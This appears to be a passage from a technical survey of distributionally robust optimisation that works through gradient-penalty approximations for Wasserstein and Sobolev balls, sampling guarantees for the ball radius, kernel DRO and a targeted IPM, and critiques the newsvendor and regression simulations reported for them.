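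The ball also contains distributions that split the mass of a training point, so we also need an upper bound. Let $H$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Any move from $x$ to $y$ raises the loss by at most $\nabla h(x)\cdot(y-x)+\frac H2\|y-x\|^2$. Averaged over all the mass, the increase is at most $\varepsilon G+\frac H2\varepsilon^2$. The shift along the gradients achieves an increase of at least $\varepsilon G-\frac H2\varepsilon^2$, so on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ the gradient penalty $\varepsilon G$ differs from the exact penalty by at most $\frac H2\varepsilon^2$.

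### An example with squared loss

Suppose the loss is $h(x)=x^2$ on the real line, the training points are 1 and 3, and the $W_2$ ball has radius 0.1. The gradients at the training points are 2 and 6, so $G=\sqrt{(4+36)/2}\approx4.472$ and the gradient penalty is $0.1\,G\approx0.447$.

The transport dual gives the exact penalty. For $\lambda>1$, the highest value of $z^2-\lambda(z-z_i)^2$ exceeds $z_i^2$ by $z_i^2/(\lambda-1)$, and the mean of $z_i^2$ is 5. The exact penalty is therefore

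$$\min_{\lambda>1}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac{5}{\lambda-1}\Big\}=2\sqrt5\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\approx0.457 .$$

The first term is the gradient penalty, and the error is $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, which equals the bound $\frac H2\varepsilon^2$ because $H=2$. The worst distribution moves the point at 1 to 1.045 and the point at 3 to 3.134.

A $W_1$ ball of the same radius gives an infinite worst case because, as with squared error earlier, ever smaller masses can move ever further. The $W_2$ ball limits mass times squared distance to 0.01, so only a millionth of the mass can move 100 units from the point at 3. This raises the expected loss by 0.0106, and longer moves raise it by even less.

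### The general theorem and its error

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, prove the approximation for $W_p$ balls with any $p>1$. With the dual exponent $q=p/(p-1)$, the penalty is

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla h(z_i)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The exponent changes because Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. The best shift moves each point a distance proportional to $\|\nabla h(z_i)\|_*^{q-1}$. In the example, the point at 3 moves three times as far as the point at 1 under $W_2$ and nine times as far under $W_{1.5}$. Under $W_\infty$, which limits every move to $\varepsilon$, both move equally far.

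For smooth losses, the theorem has three conditions:

- Near each point $z$, the gradient changes at a rate of at most $H(z)$. This function must be bounded if $p\le2$, and have a finite moment of order $p/(p-2)$ under the population if $p>2$.
- The gradients at any two points a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $M+Lr^{p-1}$, with the same constants $M$ and $L$ for every candidate loss.
- The radius is $\rho_0/\sqrt n$ for a small enough $\rho_0$.

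The error is then at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ if $p\ge2$, or $\varepsilon^p$ if $1<p<2$. For $p>2$, the constant also depends on a sample average of a power of $H$. The simpler argument for $W_2$ above works without any condition relating the radius to the sample size.

The order $\varepsilon^p$ is the best possible. If all the data are at 0 on the half-line $[0,\infty)$ and the loss is $z^p$ with $1<p<2$, the gradient penalty is 0 and the exact penalty is $\varepsilon^p$. At $p=1.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exact penalty is 0.0063, about 63% of the radius.

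The case $p=1$ is different again. In their 2017 paper, Gao and colleagues had stated a first-order result for $W_1$ and a single Lipschitz loss, with the largest gradient in the sample as the penalty. The 2022 paper shows that the approximation can be poor across a class of losses. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $h_\theta(z)=\max(0,1-\theta(1-z))^2$ with $\theta\ge1$. The slope reaches its maximum, $2\theta$, only at $z=1$, where there is almost no mass. The worst distribution moves the mass nearest to 1 onto that point, and for $\theta\le1/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ the exact penalty is

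$$2\theta\varepsilon-\tfrac13\theta^2(2\varepsilon)^{3/2}.$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the second term vanishes faster than $\varepsilon$, although the paper says that no first-order expansion exists. But for any radius $\varepsilon$, the loss with $\theta=1/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ has an exact penalty only two thirds as large as the Lipschitz penalty. At $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $\theta=10$, the exact penalty is 0.067 and the Lipschitz penalty is 0.1.

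Many networks and cost functions have kinks, where the gradient jumps. For example, the loss $\min(2x,1)$ has a kink at 0.5. At a training point of 0.45, the gradient is 2, so a linear approximation gives a rise of 0.2 for a move of 0.1, but the loss rises by only 0.1 before levelling off. Gao and colleagues show that the extra error comes from training points within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of a kink. If the population has a bounded density near the kinks, the share of such points is also of order $\varepsilon$, which makes the extra error of order $\varepsilon^2$, apart from sampling error.

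Different models have kinks in different places, so the theorem also limits the complexity of the set of possible kinks. For finite $p$, it also requires every gradient to be at least a fixed fraction of the overall gradient norm. The hinge loss fails this condition because it is flat beyond a margin of 1. Two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units are one class that qualifies. These units multiply negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. With bounded inputs and weights, a continuous input distribution and a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the error for $W_2$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

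### How the optimal model changes

These results concern a fixed loss or hold uniformly over a class. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, differentiate the min-max problem itself. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be its optimal value over a $W_p$ ball with $1<p<\infty$, and let $\Theta_0$ be the set of models that are optimal in ordinary training. Their sensitivity theorem states that

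$$V'(0)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta_0}\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla h_\theta\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $P$ may be any distribution with a finite $p$-th moment, not only a training set. The gradient must be continuous in the data and the model, and must grow no faster than the $(p-1)$-th power of the size of the data point. Robust optimal models must also exist for small radii and approach $\Theta_0$ as the radius shrinks. The theorem does not assume that second derivatives exist, so it gives no rate for the error.

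If several models tie for the lowest loss in ordinary training, the one with the smallest gradient norm is the best choice for the robust problem. Keeping that model as the radius grows from zero gives the same worst-case loss, to first order, as optimising again. The optimal model still changes with the radius, and a second theorem gives the rate.

Linear regression with squared error illustrates both theorems. If the inputs can move but the targets cannot, a formula by Blanchet, Kang and Murthy gives the exact worst case over a $W_2$ ball:

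$$\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2=\mathrm{MSE}+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. The middle term is the gradient penalty and the last is its error. Suppose that there is one input with a mean square of 1, and that ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 2 and an MSE of 1. The second theorem predicts a robust coefficient of $2-\varepsilon$, which is 1.9 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The exact value is 1.8995. Bartl and colleagues also simulated 2,000 observations with ten inputs, and the predicted changes in the coefficients of a related method, the square-root lasso, closely matched the computed ones.

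For a smooth loss, the next term in the expansion depends on the loss's curvature. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives it on the real line as $\frac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_P[h''v^2]$, where $v$ is the best first-order shift. For $h(x)=x^2$ and $W_2$, this gives the correct error, $\varepsilon^2$. But the theorem doesn't cover this example, because it requires a distribution without atoms and a strong form of concavity. Training sets consist of atoms and few training losses are concave, so in practice the formula is an unproven guide to the size and sign of the error.

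### The Sobolev IPM

$W_2$ is a transport distance but not an IPM. Under any IPM, the distance from $P$ to the mixture $(1-t)P+tQ$ is $t$ times the distance from $P$ to $Q$, whereas moving a share $t$ of a point mass by one unit gives a $W_2$ distance of $\sqrt t$. Doubling the radius of an IPM ball at most doubles the penalty, but in the squared-loss example the $W_2$ penalty more than doubles, from 0.457 at radius 0.1 to 0.934 at radius 0.2.

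One of the test classes that Husain lists nevertheless leads to a root-mean-square gradient. The $\mu$-Sobolev IPM uses the functions with $\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla f\|^2\le1$, for a distribution $\mu$ that the user fixes in advance. If $\mu$ has a positive density, the gauge of a smooth loss is $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla h\|^2}$. The radius times the gauge bounds the penalty for any IPM ball, so every $Q$ in this one satisfies

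$$\mathbb{E}_Q h-\mathbb{E}_P h\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla h\|^2}.$$

This bound holds at every radius and has no remainder term.

The Sobolev IPM with $\mu=P$ is close to $W_2$ for nearby distributions. Suppose $P$ has a density and each point $x$ moves to $x+\varepsilon v(x)$. The average of a test function $f$ changes by about $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_P[\nabla f\cdot v]$. If $v$ is the gradient of some function, as it is for optimal small moves under $W_2$, the largest such change over test functions in the Sobolev class is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\|v\|^2}$, which is also the $W_2$ distance to first order. Mathematicians call the Sobolev IPM a negative Sobolev norm of $Q-P$ because it is dual to a norm on gradients.

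For distributions further apart, $W_2(P,Q)$ is at most twice the Sobolev distance $d$ with $\mu=P$. This bound follows from the path of mixtures $P_t=(1-t)P+tQ$, whose speed in $W_2$ is the Sobolev norm of $Q-P$ with $\mu=P_t$. The density of $P_t$ is at least $1-t$ times that of $P$, so the speed is at most $d/\sqrt{1-t}$, which integrates to $2d$ over the path. The Sobolev ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore lies inside the $W_2$ ball of radius $2\varepsilon$.

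No inequality holds in the other direction, because the Sobolev ball with $\mu=P$ excludes some very small shifts. If $P$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, shifting it by 0.01 gives a $W_2$ distance of 0.01 but an infinite Sobolev distance, since a test function can be flat on $[0,1]$ and arbitrarily steep beyond it. If $P$ has two separate clusters, the ball excludes any transfer of mass between them, since a test function can take different constant values on the two clusters. Choosing a $\mu$ that also covers the gaps in the support of $P$ and the region around it allows both kinds of change, but the penalty then includes gradients at inputs that may never occur.

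The problem is worse when $P$ is a training set. In two or more dimensions, a function can have an arbitrarily tall spike at a point and still have a tiny mean squared gradient if the spike is narrow enough. So if $\mu$ has a bounded density, every $Q$ that puts less mass than $P$ on a training point is infinitely far from $P$. The ball then contains only $P$, as it does when $\mu$ is the training set itself, so the bound is correct but protects against no shift. To get a useful ball, the user must first give $P$ a density, for example by adding noise to the data.

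In one dimension, a ball around a training set can contain other distributions. The squared Sobolev distance is then $\int(F_Q-F_P)^2/\mu\,dx$, where $F_P$ and $F_Q$ are the cumulative distribution functions and $\mu(x)$ is the density. In the squared-loss example, with the data space restricted to $[0,4]$ and $\mu$ uniform on it, the Sobolev penalty at radius 0.1 is 0.462, and the exact worst case raises the expected loss by 0.45. The worst distribution moves 2.2 per cent of the total mass from 1 to 3 and 3.9 per cent from 3 to 4. The worst distribution for $W_2$ moves both points slightly and is far outside this ball, at a Sobolev distance of 0.42.

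### Which gradient to penalise

The table compares four penalties for the same loss, training points, data space $[0,4]$ and radius of 0.1.

| Ball | Penalty: 0.1 times | Value | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | average gradient norm at the data | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| $W_2$ | root-mean-square gradient norm at the data | 0.447 | 0.457 |
| Sobolev, uniform $\mu$ | root-mean-square gradient norm over $[0,4]$ | 0.462 | 0.45 |
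| $W_1$ | Lipschitz constant | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The penalties for $W_\infty$ and $W_2$ are estimates, and they are too low here because the loss is convex. The Sobolev and Lipschitz penalties are upper bounds. The $W_\infty$ and $W_2$ penalties are the easiest to compute for a network, since they need only the gradient at each training point. The average gradient suits an attacker who can alter every input by the same small amount. The root-mean-square gradient gives more weight to the steepest points, so it suits shifts that may affect some inputs much more than others. The Lipschitz constant also covers rare, distant moves, but it is hard to compute.

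All four penalties depend on the slope of the loss, whereas reweighting the sample leads to a penalty on the spread of the losses. Bartl and colleagues contrast their theorem with a result by Lam for Kullback–Leibler balls of radius $\varepsilon^2$, where the first-order term is $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(h)}$. This term is zero if every training point has the same loss, however steep the loss is at those points.

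### What the gradient penalty misses at a fixed radius

A first-order theorem guarantees that the error is small for a small enough radius, but certifying a model at a given radius, such as 0.1, requires a bound on the error at that radius. For $W_2$, the sum $\varepsilon G+\frac H2\varepsilon^2$ is an upper bound on the penalty, but it requires the constant $H$, which is infinite for a loss with kinks and hard to bound tightly for most smooth networks.

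The gradient penalty can be zero when the exact penalty is not. The earlier linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$ has a margin of 3 at its only training point, so its hinge loss has zero gradient there. Under $W_2$ with radius 0.1, the worst distribution moves 1.6 per cent of the mass by 0.8 and raises the expected loss by 0.031. Similarly, if a squared-error regression model fits every training point exactly, its loss gradients at those points are zero, but the formula by Blanchet and colleagues gives an exact penalty of $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, which is 100 when $\|\beta\|_*=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

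Training makes the problem worse because it searches over many models, some of which may have a small gradient at the data but high curvature. For a single training point at 0, the loss $1-\cos(kx)$ has zero gradient for every $k$. With $k=10\pi$, moving the point by 0.1 raises the loss from 0 to its maximum of 2. For each fixed $k$, the approximation becomes accurate as the radius shrinks, but at any fixed radius it fails when $k$ is large enough. The constants $M$ and $L$ in the theorem by Gao and colleagues rule this out by limiting how fast the gradient of any candidate loss can change. A gradient penalty at the training points does not limit this, so a guarantee for the trained model needs a separate bound on its curvature.

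## Sampling guarantees: how large the ball must be, and the simulations that test them

The worst expected loss over a ball bounds the loss on new data if the ball contains the population those data come from. Let $P^\star$ be the population and $P$ the training set. If the ball contains $P^\star$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, then with at least that probability

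$$\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}h_\theta\;\le\sup_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q h_\theta\qquad\text{for every model }\theta .$$

The bound holds for all models at once, so it also holds for the model that training selects. A bound that holds separately for each fixed model may fail for the selected one. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess the labels of 20 points at random, so each has a true error rate of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies with 95 per cent confidence that a given classifier's true error rate is at most 0.27 above its rate in the sample. But with probability 99.7 per cent, the best of the 1,000 makes at most 4 mistakes, which gives it a bound of at most 0.47, below its true error rate of 0.5.

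### How the radius depends on dimension

Under MMD, the distance between sample and population is the length of the error in the mean embedding. If the kernel satisfies $k(x,x)\le1$, the sample's embedding is an average of $n$ independent vectors of length at most 1. Its mean squared error is therefore at most $1/n$ in any number of dimensions. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the radius

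$$\varepsilon=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term accounts for the average distance and the second for its variation between samples. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.034. Staib and Jegelka's formula has a 2 in place of the 1 and gives 0.044. A Gaussian kernel is never negative, so replacing one training point changes the distance by at most $\sqrt2/n$ instead of $2/n$, and the same argument gives a radius of 0.027.

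The radius for $W_1$ is much more sensitive to dimension, because most of the population must lie near some training point. Suppose that $P^\star$ is uniform on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions and that the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. The region within $r$ of the training points has a volume of at most $n(2r)^d$. It follows that for every possible sample

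$$W_1(P^\star,P)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

| Dimensions | Lower bound on the $W_1$ radius for $n=10{,}000$ | Lower bound on $n$ for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 million |
| 100 | 0.45 | $2.9\times10^{69}$ |

For comparison, no two points in the cube are more than 1 apart. Data that lie on a surface of lower dimension need a smaller radius. For populations with light tails, Zeng and Lam cite a theorem by Fournier and Guillin that gives a sufficient radius, which also shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ when $d>2$. The radius depends on constants that the theorem does not specify, so the theorem gives only the rate at which the radius shrinks.

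A $\chi^2$ ball around the empirical distribution can contain the true distribution only if the data take finitely many values. Zeng and Lam give an explicit radius for this case, but their theorem requires $n\ge10^6m^2/(p_{\min}^3\delta^2)$, where $m$ is the number of values and $p_{\min}$ the smallest probability. For a fair coin and $\delta=0.05$, this means at least 12.8 billion tosses. The requirement comes from a loose bound on an approximation error. With only 10,000 tosses, the ball contains the true distribution with probability above 99.99 per cent.

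### Covering only the losses in use

The bound holds if the ball contains the population, but it can also hold if the ball does not. A Lipschitz penalty is large enough if, for every loss in use, it exceeds the gap between the population average and the sample average. For linear losses $h(z)=\beta^\top z$ on the earlier cube in 100 dimensions, this gap is at most the largest error in any coordinate's mean multiplied by the Lipschitz constant, which is the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 points, all 100 errors are below about 0.020 with 95 per cent probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. A radius of about 0.020 is therefore enough for every linear loss, although a ball that contains the population needs a radius of at least 0.45.

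Rui Gao proved a more general result of this kind. As Zeng and Lam summarise it, the population loss of every model in a class is at most its training loss, plus a penalty of order $1/\sqrt n$ that is proportional to a gradient norm or Lipschitz constant, plus a remainder of order $1/n$. Fang and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes a light-tailed population. The sufficient radius also depends on the class of models, so a user who adds more flexible models must recalculate it.

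### A guarantee that depends on the best model

Zeng and Lam use coverage to compare the model that DRO selects with the best model in the class. Let $\hat h$ be the loss of the selected model and $h_*$ the loss of the model with the lowest expected loss in the population. If the ball contains $P^\star$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\hat h\;\le\;\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q\hat h\;\le\;\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q h_*\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}h_*+2\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h_*),$$

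where $Q$ ranges over the ball. The middle inequality holds because DRO selects the model with the lowest worst case. The last holds because every $Q$ in the ball is within $2\varepsilon$ of $P^\star$, by the triangle inequality. For MMD with $n=10{,}000$ and 95 per cent confidence, the excess loss is at most 0.069 times the kernel norm of $h_*$.

In ordinary training, the training loss of the selected model may be below its population loss, so the first step fails. The standard analysis bounds the sampling error over the whole class, and that bound grows with the class. Adding models does not change the DRO bound unless one of them is better than the current best. The argument needs only an upper bound on the worst case, so the guarantee also holds for training with the simple penalty $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}$, which doesn't require solving the exact min-max problem.

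The guarantee is weaker than the standard one for small classes. With two models whose losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the excess loss of ordinary training by 0.030 at the same sample size and confidence. The MMD bound is at least 0.069 if $h_*$ reaches 1, since the kernel norm is never below the largest absolute value. It also requires $h_*$ to lie in the kernel space. For smooth losses outside a Gaussian space, Zeng and Lam prove a bound in which one term shrinks only as $(\log n)^{-d/16}$. With five-dimensional data, increasing $n$ from 100 to a million reduces that term by 29 per cent. (Their text gives the exponent as $-16/d$, which does not follow from the bound.)

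### Kernel DRO: a function that lies above the loss

An MMD ball has a small radius in high dimensions, but finding its worst distribution still means searching over all distributions. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace this with a search for a function $f$ in the kernel space $\mathcal H$ and a constant $f_0$ that together lie above the loss:

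$$\min_{f_0\in\mathbb R,\;f\in\mathcal H}\Big\{f_0+\mathbb{E}_P f+\varepsilon\|f\|_k\;:\;h(z)\le f_0+f(z)\ \text{for all }z\Big\}.$$

Every such pair gives an upper bound on the worst case, because $\mathbb{E}_Q h\le f_0+\mathbb{E}_Q f$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q f$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}_P f$ by at most $\varepsilon\|f\|_k$. Their duality theorem proves that the lowest such bound equals the worst case if the data space is compact, the loss is upper semicontinuous and the ambiguity set satisfies a mild condition. The formula agrees with Husain's, because if $h_2=f$ and $h_1=h-f$, the smallest possible $f_0$ is $\sup h_1$ and the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_P h+J_P(h_1)+\varepsilon\|h_2\|_k$.

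The loss need not belong to the kernel space. For example, let the data space be $[-1,1]$, with a loss of 1 at the point 1 and 0 elsewhere, a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and $P$ a point mass at $-1$. The loss is discontinuous, so its kernel norm is infinite and the norm penalty gives no bound. However, a suitable multiple of $k(1,\cdot)-k(-1,\cdot)$, plus 0.5, rises smoothly from 0 at $-1$ to 1 at 1, so it never falls below the loss. The multiple has norm 0.760, so the penalty is at most $0.760\varepsilon$. Moving a mass of $0.760\varepsilon$ from $-1$ to 1 uses exactly the radius $\varepsilon$ and attains this bound.

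The inequality $h\le f_0+f$ must hold at infinitely many points. Zhu and colleagues propose one algorithm that uses a standard convex solver and another, for larger problems, that updates $f$ by stochastic gradient steps. A common shortcut enforces the inequality only at sampled points, which can underestimate the worst case because the adversary can then put mass only on those points. In the example, a sample that misses the point 1 gives a penalty of 0.

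The choice of kernel also matters. Zhu and colleagues show that the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$ gives an MMD of zero between any two normal distributions with mean 0, whatever their variances, so a ball of radius 0 around one contains all the others. With the kernel $(1+xy)^2$, a ball of radius 0 is the set of distributions with the sample's mean and variance, as in Scarf's inventory problem. A limited test class makes it easier for the ball to contain the population, but the ball then also includes many more distributions that the decision must guard against. A large radius has the same effect with a Gaussian kernel. Zhu and colleagues note that a radius of 2 admits every distribution, and $\sqrt2$ is enough because the kernel is never negative.

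Zeng and Lam tested their guarantee by simulating the sampled version. The data $z$ were uniform on $[-B,B]^5$ and the loss was $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z^\top(\theta-v)$, with $v$ a known vector. Ordinary training sets $\theta$ to $v$ minus the sample mean of $z$, so its expected excess loss is $5B^2/(6n)$, or about 42 for $B=100$ and $n=200$. The average excess loss of MMD DRO over 500 trials was below $10^{-20}$. With $B=1$ and $n=50$, the average excess loss of MMD DRO was practically zero at every radius from 0.5 to 1, while the theorem gives a radius of 0.49 for 95 per cent confidence.

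The example is very favourable to DRO. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero for every data point, so the best model has a kernel norm of zero and the bound on the excess loss is also zero. Even guarding against all possible distributions would select $v$, so no radius is too large. The comparison with ordinary training also uses the best radius from a grid. The simulation therefore confirms the theorem but does not measure what DRO gains or loses when caution can raise the expected loss.

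### The targeted IPM

Fang and colleagues make the losses in use the test class itself. Their ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $\mathbb{E}_Q\|z\|^2\le\Omega$ that also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_Q h_\theta-\mathbb{E}_P h_\theta-\varepsilon\big)_+\Big]\le0 ,$$

where $(a)_+=\max(a,0)$ and $\mu$ is any distribution that covers the whole set of candidate decisions. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero. Since the losses vary continuously with $\theta$, the condition holds exactly when no candidate's expected loss rises by more than $\varepsilon$. The second-moment limit $\Omega$ must be above the sample's value and no lower than the population's, which the user has to assume or estimate.

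To extend the sampling bound from one candidate to all of them, they cover the decision set with a fine grid and use the fact that nearby candidates have similar losses. If there are $D$ decision variables, this replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ in the bound with

$$D\log(1+2RL\sqrt n)+\log(1/\delta),$$

and adds $2/\sqrt n$ to the radius. Here $R$ is the largest size of a decision and $L$ limits how fast the expected loss changes with it. For losses between 0 and 1 with $R=L=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.073 for 10 decision variables and 0.18 for 100. The rate in $n$ doesn't depend on the dimension of the data, which is why the paper calls it dimension-free. But $L$ increases with $\Omega$, which often grows with that dimension, and linear regression has one decision variable for each input.

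The method needs only a bound for one candidate at a time, so it adapts easily to unusual data. For bounded losses from a Markov chain, whose successive observations are dependent, the error bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ measures the dependence. At $\lambda=0.9$, achieving the same bound for one candidate requires 19 times as many observations as it would with independent data. Similar results cover losses with moderately heavy tails and datasets that record outcomes only for selected people, such as applicants who received a loan.

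Fang and colleagues also claim a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ when a fixed share of the data is arbitrary outliers. They divide the data into blocks, average the loss within each block and take the median of the averages. The median is reliable only if most blocks contain no outliers. With 20 per cent outliers, this can require more than $0.4n$ blocks, so each block has at most two points however large the sample is. Their proposition therefore allows only values of $\delta$ that shrink exponentially with $n$, and for those values the error bound never falls below about five standard deviations of the loss.

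No other estimator can achieve the claimed rate either. In one case, the true loss is always 0 and the outliers are all 1. In another, the true loss is 1 a quarter of the time and the outliers are all 0. Both datasets contain about 20 per cent ones, but the true means are 0 and 0.25, so any estimate is off by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases.

### The dual and its sampled version

The dual problem for the targeted IPM resembles kernel DRO. It covers the loss of a candidate $\theta$ from above with a constant, a multiple of $\|z\|^2$ and a positive combination of the candidates' own losses:

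$$h_\theta(z)\le\alpha+\beta\|z\|^2+\int h_{\theta'}(z)\,\nu(d\theta')\quad\text{for all }z .$$

The worst case is the lowest value of $\alpha+\beta\Omega+\int(\mathbb{E}_P h_{\theta'}+\varepsilon)\,\nu(d\theta')$ over all such covers. The penalty is below its maximum of $\varepsilon$ if some cover gives a lower value than $h_\theta$ itself does, for example when the loss is constant and $\alpha$ alone covers it.

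The sampled version combines only the $M$ randomly drawn candidates. This restriction can only raise the bound, whereas the sampled version of kernel DRO can underestimate the worst case.

Fang and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 data points in 5, 25 and 100 dimensions, with $\varepsilon=0$ and a known best decision. With $M=500$, the average loss was about 1 per cent above the optimum for bounded data and 1 to 2 per cent above for heavy-tailed data. They conclude that the method does not suffer from the curse of dimensionality. However, the loss depended on the data only through four fixed projections, so the problem had at most four relevant dimensions in every case.

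### The newsvendor simulation

Fang and colleagues then tested the whole method on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock of three products before knowing the demand. Each unit of unmet demand cost 1, and each unsold unit cost 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the product. The objective was the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Demands were independent, with means of 5, 6 and 6, and came from four families of distributions: truncated normal, rescaled $\chi^2$, lognormal and Pareto.

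Each of 50 trials used between 10 and 150 observations, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for choosing the radius, and measured the cost on 10,000 new observations. The baselines were ordinary training and $W_2$ DRO. A $W_1$ ball would have given the same orders as ordinary training, because the Lipschitz penalty is the same for every order. Whatever the order, each extra unit of unmet demand adds 1 to the cost.

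The targeted method had the lowest average cost for all four families. Its lead was small for truncated normal demand and clearer for the families with heavier tails. In further trials with lognormal demand, all three methods performed similarly for one product, but the targeted method's advantage grew with three and five products. With five products, the costs of $W_2$ DRO also varied much more between trials.

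These results show how well the method works with a tuned radius, but they do not test the sampling guarantee. In the simulation, $\Omega$ was the second moment of the training sample, so the ambiguity set excludes the population whenever the population's second moment is larger. The smallest samples also had only eight training points and two validation points, so the worst 5 per cent of training outcomes was the single worst one.

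### The regression simulation

In the second simulation, Fang and colleagues compared the targeted IPM, with median-of-means estimates, against standard Wasserstein DRO and two versions of an outlier-robust Wasserstein method by Nietert and colleagues. The task was linear regression with absolute error when 20 per cent of the data were outliers. The clean responses followed the true coefficients without noise. Each outlier had its inputs multiplied by $C$ and its response multiplied by $-C^2$ and then increased by 0.1. At $C=10$, the outliers therefore almost fit a linear model whose coefficients are $-10$ times the true ones. They ran 50 trials for each setting, with 10 to 100 observations and 1, 5, 10 or 50 inputs.

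Standard Wasserstein DRO barely improved with more data because its ball was centred on the contaminated sample. The outlier-robust versions worked reasonably well with few inputs but lost their advantage as the number grew, and the targeted method was clearly the best with 50 inputs. In trials with 50 observations and 10 inputs, $C$ varied from 5 to 20. The error of the outlier-robust versions peaked at moderate values of $C$, where the outliers do damage but are too close for the method to discard reliably. The targeted method's error hardly changed.

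The source of this advantage is unclear, because the targeted method differed from its competitors in both the ambiguity set and the use of medians. No competitor minimised the median-of-means loss without an ambiguity set. Ordinary regression with absolute error was also run, but the paper does not report the results. The radius and the number of blocks were both chosen by validation on held-out data. With 100 observations, each block had two or three points, so the simulation cannot confirm a rate that depends on ever larger blocks.

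### Shifts that the losses cannot detect

In the newsvendor problem, the cost is a sum over products, so its average depends only on each product's demand distribution. Fang and colleagues use a similar example to show that the Wasserstein distance can be large between distributions that have the same expected loss for every decision. The targeted IPM ignores such differences, so its ball contains every joint distribution with the same individual demand distributions as its centre, even at radius 0.

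This does no harm if the objective is the expected cost, since the change affects no candidate's expected cost, but it matters for other objectives. Suppose two products each have a demand of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the seller orders nothing. The expected cost is 10 whether or not the demands are related. The average cost over the worse half of outcomes is 15 if the demands are independent and 20 if they always coincide.

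The newsvendor simulation used an objective of this kind, while its test class contained only the ordinary costs. The method therefore protected against demands that surge together, although the simulated demands were independent. This extra protection may explain part of the method's advantage. That would fit the finding that the methods performed similarly for one product, where no dependence is possible, and that the gap grew with the number of products. Fang and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the dimension-free rate. Repeating the simulation with expected cost as the objective would help to separate the two explanations.

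A user who changes the objective after training loses the targeted ball's guarantee. For example, a seller may later decide that running out of both products at once is especially costly. A $W_1$ ball that contains the population still bounds the expected value of any new loss with a known Lipschitz constant, but the targeted ball may give no useful bound.

### The radius for a real shift

All the radii above cover only the difference between a sample and the population it came from, and they shrink to zero as the sample grows. If the model will face a different population $P_{\text{test}}$, the ball must also cover the distance between the two populations. For MMD with a kernel bounded by 1, Zeng and Lam prove that the radius

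$$\varepsilon=d_{\mathcal F}(P^\star,P_{\text{test}})+\frac{1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

is sufficient, and that the excess loss on the new population is then at most $2\varepsilon$ times the kernel norm of the loss of the best model for that population. They prove a similar result for $W_1$. If the MMD between the populations is 0.1, the radius is 0.134 with 10,000 observations and 0.103 with a million. More training data cannot reduce it below 0.1.

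The theorem takes the distance between the populations as given, and the training data contain no information about it. Tuning the radius on held-out training data doesn't help, because those data come from the old population. Unlabelled inputs from the new population can reveal a change in the distribution of inputs, but not in how the labels depend on them.

Zeng and Lam argue that DRO has a larger advantage over ordinary training when the shift is large. Their bound for DRO multiplies the shift by the kernel norm or Lipschitz constant of one loss, while the standard bound for ordinary training multiplies it by the largest such norm or constant in the class. Their argument compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that ordinary training performs worse. It also assumes that the DRO radius covers the shift.

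The radius for a real shift has to come from knowledge of the application. Choosing it is easier for some metrics than others. A $W_1$ radius is in the units of the data, so an engineer who knows how much a new scanner changes image brightness can propose a value. For the targeted IPM, the radius is the largest rise in expected loss over all candidates. To choose it, the user must already have a bound on the harm the shift can do, which the method was supposed to provide.

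## Theorems that connect ambiguity balls to GAN training

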